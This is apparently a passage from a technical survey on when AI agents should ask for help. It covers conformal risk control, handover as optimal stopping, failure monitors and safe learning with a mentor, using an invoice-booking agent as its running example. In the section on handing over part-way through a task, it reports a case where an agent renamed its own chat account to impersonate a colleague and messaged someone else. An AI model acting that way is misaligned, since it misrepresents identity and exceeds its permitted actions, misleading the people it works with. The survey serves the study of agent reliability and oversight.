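Here ε_t is the rate the agent uses to calculate its cut-off in round t, ε is the long-run target, and miss_t is 1 if the set lacked the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.15 and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.0085, which tends to make the next set larger, and each round without a miss raises it by 0.0015.

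The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If ε_t falls below 0, the agent keeps every answer and cannot miss, so the rate can never go lower than −0.0085. Adding up all the changes over T rounds gives

misses − 0.15T = (ε_1 − ε_{T+1})/γ.

If the agent starts at 0.15, the right-hand side is at most 0.1585/0.01, or about 16. The agent therefore makes at most 165 misses in the first 1,000 rounds and 1,515 in the first 10,000, on any sequence.

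But the long-run average allows very bad short periods. Suppose the agent's sets are right 567 times in a row, as they might be while it handles invoices from familiar suppliers. The rate ε_t then climbs to 1, and the sets shrink. If the company starts buying from a new country, the agent can miss 118 times in a row before the method makes it include every account in the set. Coverage over the whole period is still 83%. If the agent was confident in one wrong account each time, it books all 118 invoices wrongly without asking for help.

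A larger step size shortens the longest possible run of misses. With γ = 0.05, that run is 24 misses, but each miss changes the rate by more than four percentage points, so the sets and the number of questions fluctuate more. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls average coverage over the stream a weaker guarantee than the usual one. The method, like others that adjust after every outcome, also requires someone to check the invoices that the agent books alone.

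### Limiting the expected harm

A prediction set treats every miss as equally bad. *Conformal risk control* extends the method to any loss that has a known maximum and never increases as the agent becomes more cautious. If B is the maximum loss and α the highest acceptable average, the developer picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the n held-out cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding B allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the developer already knew the new case's loss and picked the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 cases, then by exchangeability the new case's expected loss would be at most α. The actual rule is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is also at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then with 400 examples and α = 0.15 the rule allows at most 59 misses, which gives the 341st score again.

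The loss can also be measured in dollars. Suppose a wrong booking costs between $20 and $1,000 depending on the invoice, a booking by the bookkeeper costs nothing, and the company accepts an average loss of $10 per invoice. With 400 held-out invoices, the agent can use the lowest confidence cut-off at which its wrong bookings on those invoices cost at most 401 × $10 − $1,000 = $3,010 in total. Rare but very expensive mistakes raise the maximum loss, B, so they require many more examples. If the worst booking cost $5,000, no cut-off would meet the condition with 400 examples, even one at which the agent made no mistakes.

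For a language model that may abstain, a natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or "I don't know". With 400 questions and a limit of 5%, the developer picks the lowest confidence cut-off at which the model gives at most 19 wrong answers. The probability that it answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%.

That 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers only 100 of the 400 questions and gets 19 wrong, it meets the limit even though 19% of its answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aims to control the error rate among the answers the model gives, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image classifiers. The basic version of conformal risk control does not apply to this rate, because greater caution can increase it. For example,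 a model that gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has an error rate of 10%. If a higher cut-off removes 50 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, the rate rises to 20%.

Conformal rules can also catch errors that several models agree on. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* cites a system that has language models debate a case, then either acts on their conclusion or escalates the case. It intercepted 81.9% of the cases where the models had agreed on a wrong answer. But its guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so it doesn't ensure the same protection when the other models in a debate argue for a wrong answer.

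## Handing over part-way through a task

An agent working on a long task can ask for help at any step, and it learns more about how the task is going as it works. If it asks early, it may take up the helper's time on a task it would have finished well alone. If it waits, it uses up more steps and may build on a mistake.

Suppose the invoice agent now has to reconcile a supplier's whole account, which takes 20 steps such as looking up payments and matching them to invoices. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair a mistake, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To have a 95% chance of finishing correctly, it would need a 99.74% chance of being right at each step.

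### Why steps are seldom independent

Errors in the steps of a task have causes in common, so they are not independent. Suppose half the accounts are tidy and the agent gets 99% of steps right on them, while the other half are messy and it gets 90% right. Its average is 94.5%, so if errors were independent, it would finish 32% of 20-step tasks correctly. It actually finishes 47% correctly, the average of 82% on tidy accounts and 12% on messy ones.

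Calibrated confidence at every step does not ensure calibrated confidence for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which two steps both succeed if the same coin lands heads and both fail otherwise. A confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25%, when the true chance of success is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the task always fails, but the product is still 25%. The exact chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Lin and colleagues found that steps were more likely to succeed when earlier ones had, and that the simple product was too pessimistic beyond the first few steps.

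Mixed tasks also make it hard to tell whether the risk of failure changes during a task. In the example, the agent fails on 53% of accounts in the first 20 steps but on only 27% of the remaining accounts in the next 20, although the risk per step never changes on any account. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant failure rate as a baseline. Its author, Ord, later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with constant rates could produce the curves behind this conclusion, so the curves can't establish it.

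Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same first steps as part of a shorter task or one with twice as many steps. In every experiment, they were less accurate on those first steps in the longer task. An accuracy of 98% measured on short tasks may therefore not hold on long ones.

Mistakes can also take a long time to show. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

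### A running estimate of success

Nadeem Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats handing over to a stronger model as a problem of *optimal stopping*, the mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence and act. The agent starts with a probability that it will succeed and updates it after every step. The evidence is a signal such as how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. If a signal e has probability f₁(e) in runs that end in success and f₀(e) in runs that end in failure, then

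new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(f₁(e)/f₀(e)).

For example, a 60% chance of success means odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones halves the odds, which lowers the probability to 43%, and a second such signal lowers it to 27%. The developer has to learn f₁ and f₀ from runs with known results, because how widely a model spreads its probability is not a reliable sign of whether it is right.

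Let B be the current probability of success, L the cost of a wrong result, c the cost of handing over, k the cost of each further step and q the stronger model's accuracy. After t of T steps, handing over costs c + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing alone costs (T − t)k + (1 − B)L. Handing over is cheaper when

B < q − c/L + (T − t)k/L.

At the last step, the cut-off is q − c/L, as in the one-shot rule. It is higher at earlier steps because handing over also spares the agent the remaining steps.

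### Why it can pay to wait

The simple rule compares only handing over now with finishing alone, but the agent could also take a few more steps and then decide. Suppose a task has 40 steps at $0.20 each, a wrong result costs $100, and it costs $15 to hand over to a model that is right 90% of the time. After one step, the rule tells the agent to hand over if its chance of success is below 82.8%. An agent with a 60% chance therefore hands over, at an expected cost of $25. But suppose ten more steps, costing $2, would reveal for certain whether the agent will succeed. If it took them before deciding, it would finish alone 60% of the time, for another $5.80, and hand over 40% of the time, for $25. Including the $2, the expected cost would be $15.48.

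The optimal policy takes this into account by working backwards from the last step. If V_t(B) is the lowest expected cost from step t onward, then before the last step

V_t(B) = min{ c + (1 − q)L, k + E[V_{t+1}(next B)] }.

Waiting helps because the agent can act differently after good news than after bad. It doesn't make the agent more confident on average, because the expected next value of B equals the current one.

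Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks with these costs, here scaled to dollars:

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Right | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 60.1% | $47.90 |
| Stronger model alone | 100% | 90.1% | $24.90 |
| Simple cut-off | 68% | 93.4% | $19.50 |
| Optimal stopping | 40% | 96.0% | $15.10 |

The simple rule handed over 62% of tasks at the very first step. The optimal cut-off was only 2% at the start, rose to 8%, and jumped to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. (The last two policies beat the stronger model partly because the simulated stronger model is as likely to fail on easy tasks as on hard ones.)

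Shaikh proves that the optimal policy always sets a cut-off at each step, and the agent hands over if its probability of success is at or below that cut-off. Handing over costs the same whatever the probability is. The expected cost of continuing can only fall as the probability rises, because a higher probability now makes high probabilities later more likely. The two costs therefore cross at most once. The cut-off does not always rise over time. If each step costs $2 instead of $0.20, the cut-off is near 100% for the first 20 steps, falls to about 20% near step 37, and then rises again.

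### What a wrong estimate costs

In practice the agent has only an estimate of B. At the simple cut-off, the average extra cost of deciding with the estimate is at most

L × the average gap between the estimate and the true B.

An estimate that is off by ten percentage points on average thus costs at most $10 per task, for the same reason as with a single question. At any other cut-off, the bound needs an extra term. Suppose the agent uses a cut-off of 50% at the last step and estimates a 51% chance of success when the true chance is 49%. It finishes alone, at an average cost of $51, when handing over would cost $25. The two-point error accounts for only $2 of the $26 it loses. The optimal policy uses other cut-offs before the last step, so the simpler bound doesn't cover it.

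A calibrated estimate can still be far from the true probability. In the simulation, an agent that always says 60% would be calibrated. But if the signals reveal the result, the true probability is near 0% or 100%, and the average gap is 48 points. Shaikh therefore recommends minimising the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. The extra loss at the simple cut-off is at most L times the square root of the difference between the estimate's Brier score and the true B's.

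A further theorem bounds the gap for an estimate learned from labelled runs. Suppose there are K kinds of signal, each with probability at least ε in both successful and failing runs. Let m be the number of labelled steps from successful or from failing runs, whichever is smaller. If m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average gap at step t ≤ (t/ε) × √( ln(4K/δ) / (2m) ).

This bound is very pessimistic. With five kinds of signal, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs of 40 steps each, where 40% of the runs fail, the bound at step 10 is 1.37, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.14 takes 100,000 runs. In the simulation, which used 20 kinds of signal, the actual gap at step 10 was 0.003 after only 25 runs.

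### When signals repeat the same evidence

The threshold theorem and the sample-size bound both assume that signals are independent once the eventual result is fixed. Shaikh concedes that this is false for real tokens. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes one way the assumption can fail, in which a confidently wrong action produces a misleading observation that makes the agent look more certain at the next step. For example, if the invoice agent opens the wrong supplier's record, ten later look-ups may all agree with that record. Suppose each agreement is twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones. If the ten agreements are treated as independent, they raise the estimated chance of success from 60% to 99.9%. If they all follow from the same choice of record, they may provide only as much evidence as one signal, which would raise the estimate to 75%.

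In a simulation with correlated signals, treating them as independent raised the average cost only from $15.30 to $15.80. But that correlation faded from step to step, while a wrong record can affect everything that follows. Confident mistakes did more damage. When 30% of failing runs gave signals typical of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

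### A test with two code models

Shaikh then tested the idea on 257 short Python problems with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. Of the 97 problems that the small model failed, the large one solved 54, so even with perfect decisions about when to hand over, the two models together could solve only 83.3% of the 257 problems.

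The estimate of success used running averages of three token signals. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The signals at individual steps were less reliable. Early on, the small model was less certain in failing answers than in successful ones, but this difference vanished and briefly reversed between 25% and 55% of the way through the answer.

| Policy | Solved | Tokens, relative to small model alone |
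|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Finish, then hand over the least certain answers | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over as soon as the estimate falls below 50% | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The last policy handed over 37% of problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Stopping bad answers early saved about as many tokens as the large model added. But a token from the large model costs more to produce, so the total cost was higher than that of using the small model alone.

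Shaikh registered three predictions before the experiment, and the results supported two of them. Handing over during an answer beat waiting until the end, and the estimate became better at separating success from failure as the answer went on. The third prediction, that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, has not been tested on real models. The experiment used one fixed cut-off, so it doesn't show how much the optimal policy would add.

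### From Wald's test to monitors with guarantees

The mathematics comes from a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. An inspector checks items from a shipment one at a time. After each item, the inspector takes the probability of the results so far if the shipment is bad and divides it by their probability if the shipment is good. The inspector rejects the shipment if this ratio is high enough, accepts it if the ratio is low enough, and otherwise checks another item. Shaikh's version adds a fixed last step, unequal costs and a stronger model to hand over to.

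*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) uses a related test to decide how many times to sample a model's answer. If there are two possible answers and the model gives its preferred one 70% of the time, sampling can stop once one answer has come up four more times than the other. There is then 95% confidence that this is the model's preferred answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

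*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents without assuming that steps are independent. A second model, the verifier, scores the run after every step. The method estimates how many times more probable the sequence of scores so far is in failing runs than in successful ones, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using the highest ratio that each successful held-out run reached. Each run supplies a single number, as in conformal calibration on whole tasks, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

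The guarantee limits false alarms, which are alarms on runs that would have succeeded. To be 95% sure that at most 10% of such runs trigger an alarm, the developer needs at least 29 successful held-out runs, independent of each other and drawn from the same distribution as future runs. With exactly 29, the cut-off is the highest ratio any of them reached. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, but the developer can limit those instead by swapping the roles of success and failure.

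A calibrated score can't replace this procedure. If 20% of runs succeed and the verifier always gives a score of 20%, it is calibrated, but an alarm for every score below 30% would stop all the successful runs. Checking after every step also creates more chances for a false alarm. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but raised false alarms on 60% of successful ones. Sadhuka and colleagues' method caught 78%, with false alarms on 31%.

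*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on both false alarms and missed failures. Its monitor learns readable rules, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool call failed", and accumulates evidence each time a rule applies. The proof lets the developer use the same runs to learn the rules and set the cut-off. It assumes that runs that need intervention are exchangeable with each other, that the same holds for runs that don't, and that leaving out one run would barely change what the monitor learns. The bound on missed failures is useful only if the rules apply clearly more often in failing runs. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, stopping runs early saved 34% of a small model's tokens, and the monitor raised false alarms on 13.6% of runs that didn't need stopping. The share of correct outputs rose only from 18.3% to 21.6%.

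### Confidence trained on the final result

Another approach is to train the agent to state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. Hathidara did this in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), using rewards based mainly on the Brier score. On ALFWorld, the expected calibration error of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But much of the improvement came from the model learning that success was rare, as only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs.

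Discrimination in the first three steps also improved, from an AUROC of 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This helps it decide whether to start a task alone, but not when to hand one over because an attempt is going wrong. In TextWorld, a set of text games, the agent learned to tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps.

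Two other methods use the record of a complete run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses token probabilities from every step instead of only the last, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses a coding agent's internal activations. Estimates from complete runs can help decide whether to accept a result, but they come too late for a handover part-way through the task.

Low average error across a run can also hide problems at particular steps. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found overconfidence at late steps that didn't show up when they pooled all steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. None of these trained estimates guarantees a limit on false alarms by itself, but a developer can use any score available during a run as the input to Sadhuka and colleagues' test.

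### What the helper takes over

Shaikh's agent hands the stronger model its reasoning so far, its tool results and any documents it found. The theory assumes that the stronger model is equally accurate whenever it takes over, but a late handover may pass on an early mistake. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of 95 cases. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

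Two runs with the same chance of failure can therefore gain very different amounts from help. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. A helper who joined the "Alex Turner" run at turn 50 could have found the right colleague quickly, but would also have had to notice the renamed account and change it back.

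## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

Some mistakes cannot be fixed, even with help. Suppose the invoice agent can also send payments, and an email arrives saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. If the email comes from a fraudster and the agent pays, the company cannot get the money back. A low average error rate is not enough if one such payment can bankrupt the company, so the agent has to learn which payments are dangerous without making them.

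### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every possible action and keep the ones that work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can't be safe, using a two-action problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent isn't told which is which, and it can't go back after trying one. The two versions of the problem differ only in which action is good, so any method the agent uses picks the bad one at least half the time in one of them.

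Theorists usually avoid this by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for example because something periodically returns the agent to its starting point or because the agent can get from any situation to any other. Some instead compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly well, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and a mentor in the same place and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly as large as possible.

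An agent that can make irreversible mistakes must therefore either know the dangers in advance or have someone to ask. If it can ask, it needs to recognize when it doesn't know whether an action is safe.

### Learners that must be right or say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed an early model of such a learner, called KWIK after the paper's title. The learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. At each step it sees an input and either predicts the output or says "I don't know", in which case it observes the output. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit for any sequence of inputs.

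If there are finitely many possible rules and no noise, the learner can keep every rule that fits the evidence so far and predict only when they all agree. Each time it says "I don't know", the outcome it then sees eliminates at least one rule. In one of the paper's examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner can learn to predict fights after saying "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible group could have to say it 1,024 times.

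An agent that must never be wrong may need to ask very many questions, though. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 suppliers is a fraudster. Until the agent finds the fraudster, it can't vouch for any supplier it hasn't asked about, so it may have to ask 1,023 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it doesn't need to ask any questions, because it can trust every supplier until the fraudster takes its money and is thereby identified.

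Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, prove that permitting a few mistakes lowers the limit on "I don't know" answers for any finite set of yes-or-no rules, if the learner finds out the right answer every time. With a million rules, the limit falls from 999,999 to about 1,414 with one permitted mistake and 300 with two. For one mistake, the basic method gives the majority's answer if fewer than 1,000 of the remaining rules disagree, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 1,000 rules, and a mistake leaves fewer than 1,000, so the total is at most about 2,000. Adjusting the threshold as the method runs lowers this to about 1,414.

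An agent that must never pay a fraudster can't make this trade-off. But it may be able to tolerate mistakes that each add only a tiny risk.

### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so the agent tries to maximise it instead of the usual sum.

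At each step, the agent sees the current situation, or *state*, and either acts or asks the mentor. The agent's regret is

(product of the payoffs of the mentor's actions) − (product of the payoffs of the agent's actions),

with both products calculated on the states that the agent meets.

Sublinear regret is not enough when mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose an agent takes an extra 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each of a million steps. Its total regret is 1,000, which is only the square root of the number of steps and would count as a success by the usual standard, yet catastrophe is practically certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to shrink toward zero as the planned number of steps grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help must also approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

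The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. If it pays a suspicious supplier and nothing bad happens, it can't tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee only makes the agent nearly as safe as the mentor. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and perhaps should not go ahead without one.

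### Too few questions can make catastrophe nearly certain

The paper's first theorem is a negative result. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the agent knows all the states in advance.

The proof describes each state by a number between 0 and 1, such as the size of a payment relative to the largest one. It divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk, and a coin toss decides which. The other action has a small risk, which is zero at the edges of the section and highest in the middle. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section it hasn't asked about.

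Suppose the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps and there are 20,000 sections. At least half of the sections get no question. The agent spends about 500,000 steps in those sections and guesses wrong on about 250,000 of them. If the risk changes by at most 0.01 over a distance of 0.01, these wrong guesses can carry an average risk of one in 80,000 each. The agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−250,000/80,000), or 4%. With a billion steps, a million questions and two million sections, it is about 3 in 100 trillion.

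The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. If there were as many sections as steps, each section would be so narrow that the risk could barely rise within it, and even an agent that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe at least about 61% of the time.

This construction needs a very complicated mentor, whose choice may flip thousands of times as the payment gets larger. A real bookkeeper's policy is probably simpler, and the agent may be able to learn it.

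### Keeping each mistake small

The positive result uses two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. The other is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor did in a similar state is nearly as safe in the current one. Formally, for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

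where μ is the payoff and L is a fixed number. Neither assumption is enough alone. The negative theorem holds even with local generalization, and without local generalization a single mistake on a nearly identical state could be fatal, so the agent would have to make none at all.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. Advice about a 3 mm spot should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. But if the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, this assumption may fail if spots are described only by size. They reply that a better description would put those two spots far apart. This makes the assumption easier to accept but the distance harder to compute.

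The algorithm works as follows:

1. A default learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states it has asked about before, keeps those where the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the nearest one.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and remembers the state.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

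It also asks at random on a small share of steps to train the default learner.

Suppose the default learner proposes to pay an invoice. If the bookkeeper once paid a very similar one, the agent pays. If she held back all the similar invoices and paid only very different ones, the agent asks. An agent that checked only whether the invoice was familiar would have paid it, because it had seen many like it.

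Every mistake therefore copies something the mentor did in a state at most ε away, so by local generalization it adds at most L × ε to the risk. If the default learner makes M mistakes, the total extra risk is at most

L × ε × M.

A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful, but the agent asks more questions. If n numbers describe a state, covering all possible states takes on the order of 1/εⁿ remembered states.

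### What the proof assumes

The full list of assumptions is longer:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy and answers before the agent acts.
- The agent sees everything about the state that matters.
- Local generalization holds for some L, which the agent doesn't need to know.
- The agent has a *distance oracle*, which gives the exact distance from the current state to the nearest relevant one in its memory. It doesn't need to know how the oracle represents states.
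- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class has a finite dimension.

Which dimension must be finite depends on how the states arise. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. A finite VC dimension is enough if no group of states is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under some baseline distribution. If an adversary can pick the exact states, the proof needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

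For example, the policies "hold every payment above some amount" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep picking amounts between the largest the bookkeeper has paid and the smallest she has held.

The basic proof covers two actions. If there are more, the agent can run a separate yes-or-no learner for each one. Neither case requires the prior over possible environments used by Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor.

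### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The agent has to get the invoices paid as well as avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that collect rewards in an environment where actions can have permanent effects. It does this in three steps, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The method starts with an ordinary learner that sees the right action after every step. To make it learn only from questions, the agent asks at random steps and trains the learner on those steps alone. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by the average number of steps per question. For example, if the learner would make at most five mistakes with full feedback, it makes at most about 160 on average when the agent asks on one step in 32.

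The agent then adds the rule about unfamiliar states, which turns a limit on the number of mistakes into a limit on the total risk of catastrophe.

The last step of the proof uses the same algorithm. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into a particular set of states. If the total extra risk is at most R for all such payoffs, the agent's chance of being in any set of states stays close to the mentor's. Each time step's reward is between 0 and 1, so over T time steps the agent's expected total reward is at most (T + 1) × R below the mentor's. This part of the proof requires local generalization to hold for where actions lead. The simplest version also requires it to hold for rewards, but a variant does not.

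If R goes to zero as T grows, the average regret per step does too. So the agent can't have a fixed chance of falling early into a Hell that the mentor avoids, because it would lose a fixed share of the total reward from that alone. Earlier guarantees for such environments applied only to finitely many states, where an agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result also covers infinitely many states, which is more realistic because an agent may never see exactly the same state twice.

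### What a million steps would take

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions over T steps is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the total extra risk of catastrophe is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, this gives:

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Distance ε that triggers a question | Questions | Factor in the extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
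| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 | 0.93 |

With one number per state, the agent asks on about 3% of steps. At a minute per question, answering would take the bookkeeper about three months of full-time work. With ten numbers per state, the agent asks on more than half the steps, answering would take her over four years, and the risk bound is almost worthless. The agent would need 10²² steps to bring both the share of questions and the risk factor down to a tenth.

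The omitted factors, which include ln T, L and the dimension of the policy class, make these results worse. At a million steps, ln T is about 14, which by itself would raise the risk factor from 0.03 to 0.44. The algorithm in the 2024 paper balances questions against risk differently. In one dimension, it asks about 100,000 questions for a risk factor of 0.01.

The same exponents apply when the goal is reward. Out of a possible million, the agent's total reward could fall short of the mentor's by about 32,000 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten.

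An invoice has an amount, a date, a currency, a supplier, bank details and a covering email, so ten numbers would hardly be enough to describe it. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it is slow. The theorem shows that asking for help can make safe learning possible, but it doesn't give a workable schedule for asking questions.

Two changes could reduce the number of questions a real agent needs to ask. The algorithm starts with no knowledge and learns only from its questions, but a company usually has thousands of past invoices that show what its bookkeeper did, and these could cover much of the space before the agent starts. A developer could also look for a short description that captures most of the danger, such as how much the bank details and the amount differ from the supplier's usual ones. Describing each invoice with two numbers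 instead of ten would mean the agent needs less than a fifth as many questions. But local generalization fails if the description leaves out something important.

### Can an agent recognise unfamiliar inputs?

The proof assumes that the distance oracle never errs. Plaut and colleagues compare the oracle to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of out-of-distribution detectors, uses a European self-driving car to illustrate three ways a traffic sign can cause trouble. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within them but may hardly appear in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that does appear there. A detector that measures distance from the training data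 could flag the first two signs but would miss the third, which is close to that data. The mentor algorithm could still catch the third, because it checks whether the mentor did the same thing in a nearby state.

A detector that works well in one setting can be worse than useless in another. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, tested nine detectors on the same image model, first with everyday photographs and then with microscope images of bowel tissue. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent, where 50 is chance:

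| Detector | What it uses | Photographs | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Similarity to the names of known classes | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| Energy | Scores for all known classes | 98.5 | 43.6 |
| MSP | Highest class probability | 87.9 | 29.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from familiar images | 93.1 | 79.6 |

A detector that scores below 50% tends to rate familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. An agent that relied on it would ask for help with routine cases and act alone on the strange ones. Distance worked best on this tissue, which is encouraging for an algorithm based on distance. But on tissue images from an unrelated source, none of the nine detectors scored above about 54%.

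Wisell and Sekeh reduce the problem by testing every detector on a small labelled sample from the new setting and ignoring those that do no better than chance. On the tissue images in the table, combining all nine detectors gave 68.6% with equal weights and 78.7% with weights based on the sample. As few as 50 labelled images were enough. But the sample has to include unfamiliar images, and a company may have no examples of the surprises it worries about most.

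For agents that act over time, detection can also come too late. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests fifteen detectors on simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft and walking. A fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck motor, begins part-way through each run. The paper's own detector, ACTI, learns how the state normally changes after each action and flags changes that don't fit. It had the best average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.827 for Mahalanobis distance.

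That score is good, but not enough for a safety guarantee. When ACTI's threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the steps after a fault, it also flagged 12.8% of normal steps. If each alarm led to a question, a million normal steps would produce 128,000 needless requests. With a threshold that flagged 5% of normal steps, the first alarm came on average 11 steps after the fault began. ACTI also uses the result of each action to detect faults, so even an immediate alarm comes after the agent has acted, which may be acceptable for a worn motor but not for a payment that cannot be reversed.

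Some faults were much harder to detect. When the agent received its observations a few steps late, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68 in the two tasks that included this fault, because an old observation can look normal. In a task with a swinging arm, Mittag and colleagues weakened the effect of one action, and no detector scored above 0.65.

Test results can also make detectors look better than they are. A detector's scores often drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late steps with early ones can make this drift look like a fault. Eight of the fifteen detectors seemed to detect faults in runs that had none. In earlier work by Mittag's group, comparing each step with the same step of a normal run lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

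### When there is no mentor

An agent that has nobody to ask for help may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can abstain, which always earns 0, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting is beneficial in one known "home" state, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The agent observes a noisy version of the reward when it acts and learns nothing when it abstains.

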